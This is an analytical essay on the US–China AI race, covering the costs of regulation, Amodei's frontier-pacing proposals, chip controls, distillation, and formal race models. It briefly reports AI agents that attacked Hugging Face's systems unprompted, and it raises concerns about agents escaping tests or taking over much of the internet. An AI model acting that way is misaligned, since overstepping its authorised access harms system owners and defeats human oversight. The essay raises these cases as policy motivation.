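Supporters of safety rules use the same facts about China as their opponents. Some point out that China regulates its AI developers and that they still compete with American ones. Others argue that US companies largely invented the race and that China has a different goal. Amodei accepts that there is a race but thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down. China's experience is fairly good evidence that the US could adopt testing and reporting rules and still compete. It is much weaker evidence that the US could slow development and still compete, because China's main rules apply to public products and leave research largely alone.

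### China regulates and still competes

In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI testing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". He signed a slimmer version two weeks later, and Sheehan published a reply to Trump's argument the next day.

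Sheehan argues that the AI rules under serious discussion in the US are unlikely to ruin American developers, because China's much heavier rules did not stop Chinese ones. For four years, he says, China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules, and over the same period its developers largely caught up with American ones. When the main rule took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind and the gap looked likely to grow. He doesn't claim that regulation helped, and he advises Washington against copying China's. He thinks capital, researchers and compute matter far more than policy, and the US has more capital and compute than China.

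Some Chinese officials and industry figures go further. Lu Wei, vice chairman of an industry group that China's internet regulator supervises, told Mint that strict security "safeguards innovation". This may be partly true, since clear limits can stop a company from building a business that Beijing later bans. But Mint gives no evidence that Chinese AI would be worse without the rules.

Nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done under lighter rules. They might be a month closer to the frontier, or exactly where they are. Sheehan's comparison rules out a crippling effect but does not rule out a small one, which might matter to someone who thinks the US lead is only six months.

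China was also catching up, and regulation may hinder a follower less than a leader. A developer that waits three months for approval can study what its rivals release in the meantime, while the leading developer has fewer people to learn from.

A more serious objection is that China mainly regulates different risks. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that even the 2025 edition of China's voluntary safety framework listed threats to "ideological safety". China's approval process also lets companies keep training new models, but a law that limited training or internal use would not. Sheehan's argument therefore supports a law like the FRONTIER Act much better than it supports the SAFE AI Act.

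Opponents could also argue, less convincingly, that Chinese developers can afford strict rules because the state shares their costs. The leading developers have received little state money relative to their spending, and money cannot recover the months a company waits for approval. If subsidies did make the rules affordable, the United States could also pay for its developers' tests.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Chinese regulation. It estimates that the US has about ten times as much compute, worth one to two years of progress, and argues that safety rules would set the US back too little to change the outcome. The actual gap between the best models is shorter, because Chinese developers partly make up for having less compute by learning from US models. But a rule that caused a delay of a week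 or two would still have a small effect compared with either gap.

### The same argument in 2023

In 2023, supporters of regulation could argue that China was too far behind to benefit from American regulation. Altman had warned the US Senate that May that rules might slow American companies and let China advance faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) called such fears overblown in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay for Foreign Affairs.

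According to the essay, Chinese researchers said that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The essay also gives examples of hype. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model, impressed journalists because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched its chatbot. One Chinese chief executive joked that censorship kept Chinese models from counting to ten, because eight and nine might recall the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

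Several of the essay's claims are now out of date:

| Claim in 2023 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China trails by years, not months | The best Chinese models trail by about six to nine months |
| Chinese developers mainly reproduce and adjust foreign research | They still learn a lot from US models but also publish important techniques of their own |
| China's rules could seriously hold its developers back | The rules delayed some early chatbots, but regulators have approved 1,245 services |
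| Most Chinese models depend on Nvidia chips | Still largely true |
| Chinese developers can legally rent advanced US chips | The US has required licences for large-scale rentals since November 2026 |

The first claim was probably too strong even when it was made, because Epoch AI has not measured a gap of more than 14 months at any point since 2023. On the second claim, Chan told Congress in April 2026 that copying does not fully explain Chinese progress, because American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers.

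The essay's point that Chinese developers depend on the leaders has held up better. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared these developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* used the same comparison to argue that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

People argued for US regulation when China was weak in AI and still argue for it now that China is strong, but their arguments differ. Toner and her co-authors thought the US lead was long enough to allow for rules even if they slowed American companies. Sheehan argues that well-designed rules would hardly slow them. Now that the lead is down to months, the case for regulation depends more on his argument, which does not cover rules meant to slow development.

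### Is the race an American invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, rejects the idea that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence and dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to human-level AI is between mostly American companies, and many people who warn about China stand to gain from investments or looser rules.

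*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used the warning. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the 2026 article for Transformer, based on their joint research. In 2017, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as face recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

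*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home. The paper quotes senators from both parties at a hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America has to beat China in AI and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Defence companies had reasons to exaggerate Soviet strength during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union did have missiles. Amodei also has commercial interests, and Transformer names him among the people who did most to spread the idea of a race.

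The better evidence concerns what China is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that the case for racing assumes someone else is racing or soon will be. If China is not racing, the United States has less need to hurry. China's AI+ plan focuses on using AI across the economy and never mentions human-level AI, and the government has not gathered the country's compute into one large project.

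However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have openly said they want to build human-level AI. The Transformer article responds that they invest far less than Western companies, citing Zhipu, which had raised about $2 billion. DeepSeek has since raised $23 billion, which shows how quickly evidence about Chinese ambitions can go out of date.

The government's intentions could change as well. China's latest five-year plan says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, which commits it to little but leaves the option open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. American talk of a race could therefore make China more likely to race.

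Chinese companies could also overtake American ones without the Chinese government planning it. If US developers stopped improving their models and Chinese developers continued for ordinary commercial reasons, the Chinese models would eventually be better. Doubts about whether China is racing are therefore a reason to think the US has more time, but not that it could slow down indefinitely.

If American companies are mainly racing each other, US law can relieve much of the pressure to rush without China's cooperation. Each company may fear that a rival will release a better model while its own is still being tested. A rule that binds all of them removes that fear, as long as the delay is too short for Chinese rivals to catch up.

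### How Anthropic came to argue for a slowdown

Amodei was worried about a close race before he called for a slowdown. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, there would be "basically nothing" to stop both from pushing the technology forward. He thought a close race would also make it harder to pass laws that limited the risks.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) bases a strategy on this worry. In one of its two scenarios, the US tightens its chip controls, curbs distillation and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, China stays close behind, so companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to make rules. The paper therefore calls for extending the US lead so that the country can adopt safety rules without falling behind, whereas the usual race argument is for giving up safety rules to protect the lead.

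The essay cites Chinese state support as a sign of how well the controls work. Anthropic argues that Beijing has spent enormous sums on chips and Chinese developers still do not have enough of them. Anthropic also doubts that these developers would use a lead carefully. It reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. In May, however, Anthropic did not ask American companies to slow down.

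In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Independent testers would check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries.

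Employees of AI companies were the first to call for controlling the pace of research. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated 28 July, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The think tank IFP supported some preparation but doubted that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest first agreeing on thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. They also want to extend the US lead over China, to gain time and strengthen America's position in negotiations. They judge policies partly by whether they avoid putting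 more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.

Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet.

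The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to verify them.

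Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to The Indian Express, Amodei suggested that talks with China start with narrow subjects, such as banning AI help with biological weapons and testing powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

### Why the plan includes chip controls

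In a passage that Zilan Qian quotes, Amodei argues that until China agrees to slow down, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He concludes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

Without a longer lead, the plan would probably not give Amodei the time he wants. He wrote that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going at full speed, an 18-month slowdown would more than use up that lead. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hoped for in May would come much closer to providing the extra year or two.

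Amodei therefore wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, act against smuggling and rented chips, and prevent the theft and distillation of models. Chip controls would slow Chinese developers directly, and limits on distillation would stop them from copying new US models to catch up quickly.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei expects that widening the lead over three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits with China. He also expects agents capable of enormous damage within a year. If those agents arrive in 2027, a lead that takes years to build will come too late to help, though some controls, such as the November rule on rented chips, could work sooner.

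Some writers think Amodei's limit is too strict. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, like the ChinaTalk article, argues that Chinese developers rely on American help to keep up. If a US slowdown also slowed Chinese developers, the United States could slow down by more than its current lead.

### What Amodei wants Congress to do

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that they would apply only to frontier developers:

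| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release |
| Testing and audits | Require tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and let regulators block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees |
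| Speed limit | Make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one |
| Pacing | Let regulators stop models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety |

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. During the wait, researchers could study the new model and use it for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei doesn't suggest specific capability levels for the last principle and would let an expert agency set them.

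He still opposes stopping AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine the law with chip controls and limits on China's access to data centres abroad. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Anthropic has started testing weaker versions of these rules. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It may wait longer if these improvements fall short. It is also testing a rule that no frontier-advancing model may help with capability research for 14 days after training, compared with the 60 to 90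 days it wants the law to require. Diario TI describes these measures as experiments that Anthropic has not promised to keep.

While Anthropic waits, its rivals can continue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A delay at one company may therefore hurt that company a great deal while hardly changing the US lead over China. A legally required delay for every US developer would be fairer to Anthropic but would reduce the US lead more.

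### Is pacing a gift to China?

Trump and his allies think the United States cannot spare any time. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks said that the country is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month matters. Amodei's estimate is similar, but he would spend some of that lead on safety, whereas Sacks wants to keep all of it.

Leavy, who called the plan a gift to China, objected mainly to its effect on open-weight models. Amodei's November proposals reduce this problem by covering only frontier developers, but they might still prevent the release of an American open-weight model good enough to count as frontier.

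Extending the lead may also be harder than Amodei suggests. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that the administration had avoided harsh measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese companies over distillation. It had reason to be careful, because Beijing could respond by restricting rare earth exports again. The November rule on rented chips shows that Washington will accept some of this risk.

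Zilan Qian, who is more sympathetic to regulation, doubts that any lead would seem long enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Whenever the US lead in model quality looks safe, someone can point to another Chinese strength. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although almost two-thirds of it goes to industry. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

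Her criticism also applies to Amodei's plan. He says how much slowing would be too much, but the aim of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify when the lead is large enough to start slowing down. Setting a target in advance would solve this, such as a promise to start slowing development once the measured gap reached 12 months. Politicians would still have to keep the promise when a new Chinese model caused alarm.

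Voters may be easier to convince. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It is less clear how many would still agree if they thought China might take the lead.

### Would Anthropic be writing its own rules?

Other critics suspect Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who could shut down a model.

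Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more government control but still distrusts the plan. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. His most practical objection is that the embedded evaluators may not stay independent. He expects an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of their pay to apply for a job there eventually. If the company's backers pay the evaluators well, the evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

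The November proposals address part of this criticism, since Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators and let regulators block models. They do not remove the temptation for evaluators to join the companies they inspect. A government could reduce that temptation by paying evaluators itself and making them wait before taking a job in the industry.

Le Pogam's criticism is harder to answer. A company trying to join today's frontier developers would face the full set of rules just as it caught up. But an exemption for newcomers would leave some of the most powerful models untested. Lawmakers could instead help smaller developers pay for the tests.

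Antitrust law is a different problem for voluntary agreements between companies, because it restricts what competitors may agree to. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide to reducing that risk. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants would need the government's support. A law would remove much of the difficulty, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a pact.

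### Does the plan go far enough?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law, including the chip controls and the freedom for states to go further. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that a successful and careful company will push its rivals to be careful too, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and that its influence does more harm than good if even the most careful company is not careful enough.

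They disagree mainly about how hard the problem is. Amodei believes that good engineering, sound management and a little more time can make the risks very small. If he is right, a wait of two or three months per model could make a real difference. If researchers still did not know how to control a much smarter AI after 90 days, the company could go ahead unless a regulator intervened. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the regulator used its power to extend the wait while Chinese developers were catching up.

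### Does containment undermine cooperation?

Amodei's third step is to ask China to cooperate, but his chip policy is meant to keep China behind. Several critics think the chip policy will prevent that cooperation. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, warns that racing ahead while denying China chips could have worse results than the threat it is meant to counter. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington's early concern about misuse of AI in general became a policy of holding back China.

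The White House released its 2025 AI Action Plan during a conference in Shanghai. The plan opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the conference complained that this made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

Anthropic argues the opposite, that China will negotiate more seriously when it is far behind. The United States could also offer to relax its chip controls in return for limits on dangerous research. Beijing might find that attractive if it expected to stay short of chips for years. But it might refuse to freeze a gap that the United States had deliberately created, or doubt that Washington would ever relax the controls. Beijing would have good reason for that doubt, since Anthropic wants the US lead to last.

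The two policies are partly compatible. In September 2026, with export controls in force, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But such a channel requires much less trust than a joint slowdown, because neither country has to give up any progress.

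## How far could the leading country slow down before losing its lead?

With a lead of eight months, American developers could probably work at half speed for 16 to 29 months before Chinese developers drew level. The lower figure applies if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress at all, and the higher one if it depends on it a good deal, as several recent estimates suggest. AI could also become more dangerous as the lead shrank, because developers may take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

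### The arithmetic of a lead

Let *L* be the US lead, measured in months of normal American progress. Let *p* be the speed of American developers during a slowdown and *f* the speed of Chinese developers, both as fractions of the normal American speed. After *T* months, the remaining lead is

*L* − (*f* − *p*)*T*

and it runs out after *L* / (*f* − *p*) months. Suppose the lead is eight months and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 16 months. If Chinese developers slow to three-quarters speed, because they learn partly from American models, the lead lasts 32 months.

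A slowdown is useful because it gives safety researchers more time. In 16 months at half speed, American developers make eight months of progress, so they reach any dangerous capability eight months later than they otherwise would. If Chinese developers stay at full speed, this delay always equals the original lead. A complete stop would use up the lead in eight months and a slowdown to three-quarters speed would use it up in 32, but the delay would be eight months in both cases. Amodei's limit, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, is therefore right if Chinese developers do not slow down. If they drop to three-quarters speed when American developers drop to half, the same lead allows a delay of 16 months.

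The speeds in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

| Situation | American speed | Chinese speed | How long an eight-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps full speed | 0.5 | 1 | 16 months |
| China learns partly from US models | 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 months |
| The same, with a new Chinese subsidy | 0.5 | 0.85 | 23 months |
| The same, with tighter chip controls | 0.5 | 0.65 | 53 months |
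| China keeps full speed, but AI makes normal US research 1.5 times as fast | 0.75 | 1 | 32 months |

The subsidy raises Chinese speed by 0.1 and the chip controls lower it by 0.1, but the subsidy shortens the lead by nine months while the controls lengthen it by 21 months. The effects differ because a small change in speed matters more when the two countries are working at nearly the same speed.

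The last row concerns AI that helps with AI research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) predicts that this will favour companies with more compute, since they can run more copies of the best models. If AI doubled the speed of American research but didn't speed up China's, US developers could work at half their new speed without losing ground. But AI-assisted research is also what Amodei most wants to slow down, and Chinese developers can use AI to speed up their work too.

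Eight months is a reasonable value for the lead, *L*. ChinaTalk starts from a measured gap of six to seven months and adds two to allow for unreleased models. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would last two to four years if the leading country moved at half speed and China did not slow down.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes how long ago US models were as good as Chinese models are now from how long Chinese models will take to match the best US ones. The first is the usual measure of the gap, but it does not quite answer how long the lead would last if the US slowed down. By that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026. Moonshot is forecast to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in late December, almost nine months after that model was announced. If American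 progress had stopped when Kimi K3 came out, the lead would have lasted about five more months on that forecast. However, the forecast extends a trend from years when Moonshot always had new American models to learn from.

### How much does Chinese progress depend on American progress?

The most useful estimate comes from the think tank IFP, and ChinaTalk's analysis builds on it. The leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. Past progress suggests that this advantage alone should put them 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation (training on the outputs of US models). Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a similar estimate from the researcher Saif Khan, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

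Chinese developers probably gain somewhat more than 6.5 months from following American companies, according to ChinaTalk. They can wait until specialised training data gets cheaper, read about techniques that American companies have already proved, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

An Epoch AI essay asks how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up. Inventing better methods would not be enough, because richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying published or leaked methods helps, but a new training run still takes months, and richer companies can copy the developer's methods too. Distillation looked the most promising. It was one of several methods that helped the open model Olmo 3 outperform the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. The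 essay tentatively concludes that distillation could make a developer's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times, and it calls the evidence "patchy".

ByteDance provides a partial test. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil rivals' models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported motives: avoiding trouble with the White House and learning to overtake US developers instead of following them. Zhang did not say how many months the decision had set ByteDance back, and the company may have fallen behind partly for other reasons.

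Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without access to US models. He accepts that training on US models' outputs is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but does not think it is the main driver of Chinese progress. This is partly compatible with IFP's estimate, because a developer could gain six months from distillation and still make most of its progress through its own research and compute.

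The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025 and infers heavy copying, arguing that independent research would not produce such a steady gap. But a steady gap would also be expected if Chinese compute stayed at about the same fraction of American compute, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation.

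### What Gavin Leech's estimate covers

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, published a more detailed breakdown soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Leech guessed that 15% of the model's "outsized benchmark gains" came from distilling Anthropic's Claude, 10% from new techniques that Western developers did not already have, and 10% from real improvements that carry over to unfamiliar tasks. He attributed the other 65% to training aimed at benchmarks or common uses, and to cheating on tests.

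Leech's 15% figure was meant only to explain why one model's scores looked surprisingly good, so it doesn't show that 15% of Moonshot's progress comes from US models. He also gave no range of uncertainty. MTS Live's *America First* uses his figures to suggest that an American slowdown might slow China too, but says it is unclear how confident Leech is and calls its own argument speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability depends on public US models.

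It would be valuable to measure how much Chinese speed depends on American speed, because this greatly affects how long the lead would last. If 15% of Chinese speed depended on American speed, halving American speed would reduce Chinese speed to 92.5% of its current level, and an eight-month lead would last 19 months. If 50% depended on it, Chinese speed would fall to 75% of its current level, and the lead would last 32 months.

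### Can a follower overtake?

The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. Chinese developers can catch up with American ones by copying, but to move ahead they have to do something no American model has yet done.

This suggests a limit on how long the lead could last. If China is eight months behind and following American developers has gained it 6.5 months, it would be 14.5 months behind on its own. American developers working at half speed lose half a month of progress each month, so Chinese developers working alone would draw level after 29 months, slightly sooner than the 32 months in the table. Over 32 months at three-quarters speed, Chinese developers would lose eight months of progress, more than IFP thinks they gain from distillation.

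China could draw level in less than 29 months, because copying gives its researchers a better model to start from, a point Epoch AI makes about catching up in general. It could also take longer. Mowshowitz thinks switching from following to leading would be "huge, difficult and expensive" for China, and would take a while even if the United States stopped entirely. AI Under Heaven reports, from an unnamed source, that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

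A government that wants to keep some of its lead would have to slow down for less time than any of these figures. If China continued at full speed, the United States could work at half speed for only ten months and still be three months ahead.

Chinese developers may also benefit less from following than they do now. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that these defences will stay this effective, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers and a coding model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) also concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

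China depends on American chips as well as American models. 80,000 Hours expected American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A US slowdown would not reduce that supply, and could increase it if American companies bought fewer chips and Nvidia looked for other customers. The effect on China would therefore depend on whether the export controls held.

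### Slowing research or delaying releases

The formula treats a slowdown as a lasting drop in speed, but some measures would instead set the United States back a fixed number of months. If sixteen times as much compute is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead. If compute then grew equally fast in both countries, they would lose nothing more. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

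A subsidy that doubled the compute of China's leading developers would cut the US lead by about three months, as much as the United States would lose by developing AI at half speed for six and a half months. Money alone could not double their compute, because China cannot buy enough good chips.

Delaying releases has a different effect, because companies can keep improving their models in private. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. If following American releases saves Chinese developers about six months, the delay would set them back by roughly as much as the public gap appeared to shrink. Chinese models might then look as good as anything Americans could buy, while American companies had much better ones in their laboratories. Politicians who judged the race by public rankings would think the lead was disappearing and might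 end the policy.

Delaying a model's release protects a lead only if the delay applies to everyone who might copy the model. A company that withholds a model from the public but sells it to hundreds of businesses gives distillers many more ways to reach it. A delay also does little about dangers that arise inside a company, such as AI agents escaping from a test.

### A race in which safety costs speed

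Keeping a lead does not guarantee that the leader will use it carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how much safety a leading team gives up when a rival is close.

In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that the AI works as intended is the winner's *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

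A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower compares two results:

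- If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it cuts its safety and wins, it can expect almost *s* − Δ.

Cutting safety pays when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

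With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If a subsidy to the follower cuts the lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Halving enmity to 0.5 would return the safety level to 0.6 (0.3 divided by 0.5) and the chance of disaster to 40%. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

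The model measures the lead in units of capability, and complete safety reduces a team's capability by one unit. If complete safety would take ten months of extra work, a six-month lead counts as 0.6 units. If better research methods cut that work to six months, the same lead counts as 1, and the leader can be completely safe. Making safety work faster can therefore help as much as extending the lead, and sharing safety research with the follower need not shorten the lead.

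Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. In one version of their model with two teams, capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1. The chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether the race is close when it chooses its precautions. Extra teams usually increase the danger. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and everyone knows them, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

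### Later models

*Racing to the Precipice* implies that subsidizing the follower is dangerous only up to a point. A subsidy that moved the follower from 0.6 behind to 0.6 ahead would return the chance of disaster to 40%. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which studies subsidies directly, similarly finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants. Smaller subsidies can backfire. Even helping a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, though helping one that is much more careful usually improves it. An American subsidy meant to match China's could therefore increase the danger, even if American developers are a little more careful.

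The same paper finds that making compute more expensive for everyone improves safety only if extra compute does more for performance than for safety. If safety research needs a lot of compute, expensive chips could make developers neglect it.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the other does. The newer *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) covers races in which research creates a danger for everyone and rivals see each other's progress only after a delay. When companies can keep adjusting, information about rivals can also make them safer, because a company can slow down on condition that its rival does too. This works only if it can see whether the rival has slowed down. The 2026 paper assumes that a model creates risk only once its developer deploys it, which does not fit the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging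 Face's systems in July.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds uncertainty about who will win. If two countries both pause, the one ahead by Δ eventually wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>)

where *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and σ measures how unpredictable the technology is. Measure both Δ and σ in months, and suppose the lead falls from eight months to four. With σ at 4, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 73%. With σ at 16, it falls only from 62% to 56%. People who think that the path to very powerful AI is hard to predict should therefore worry less about losing a few months of lead. The paper's title suggests its conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

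*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a delay improves safety by giving researchers time to learn how to make AI safe. Their probability of success after τ months is 1 − *e*<sup>−λτ</sup>, where λ is the speed at which they learn. If λ is 0.1, eight months give a 55% chance of success and 16 months give 80%, so each extra month helps less than the one before. If λ is 0.01, even 16 months give only 15%, and a slowdown of that length would achieve little.

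### What the models leave out

The formal race models are useful for identifying which changes would matter, but they can't be used to estimate how dangerous a real slowdown would be, because nobody has measured enmity, the speed of safety research or how much a developer would have to give up to be completely safe. They also leave out several factors relevant to the race with China.

Most analyses treat each country as a single developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that private companies and smaller countries could also be in the race. The pressure to neglect safety could come mostly from competition among American companies, in which case a larger lead over China would not relieve it.

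*Racing to the Precipice* treats each team's capability as fixed, but real developers learn from one another. The large AI companies are all within about a year of each other, which AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes to copying among them. A leader that speeds up so that it can do more safety work therefore also speeds up its followers. Safety methods can spread the same way if developers publish them.

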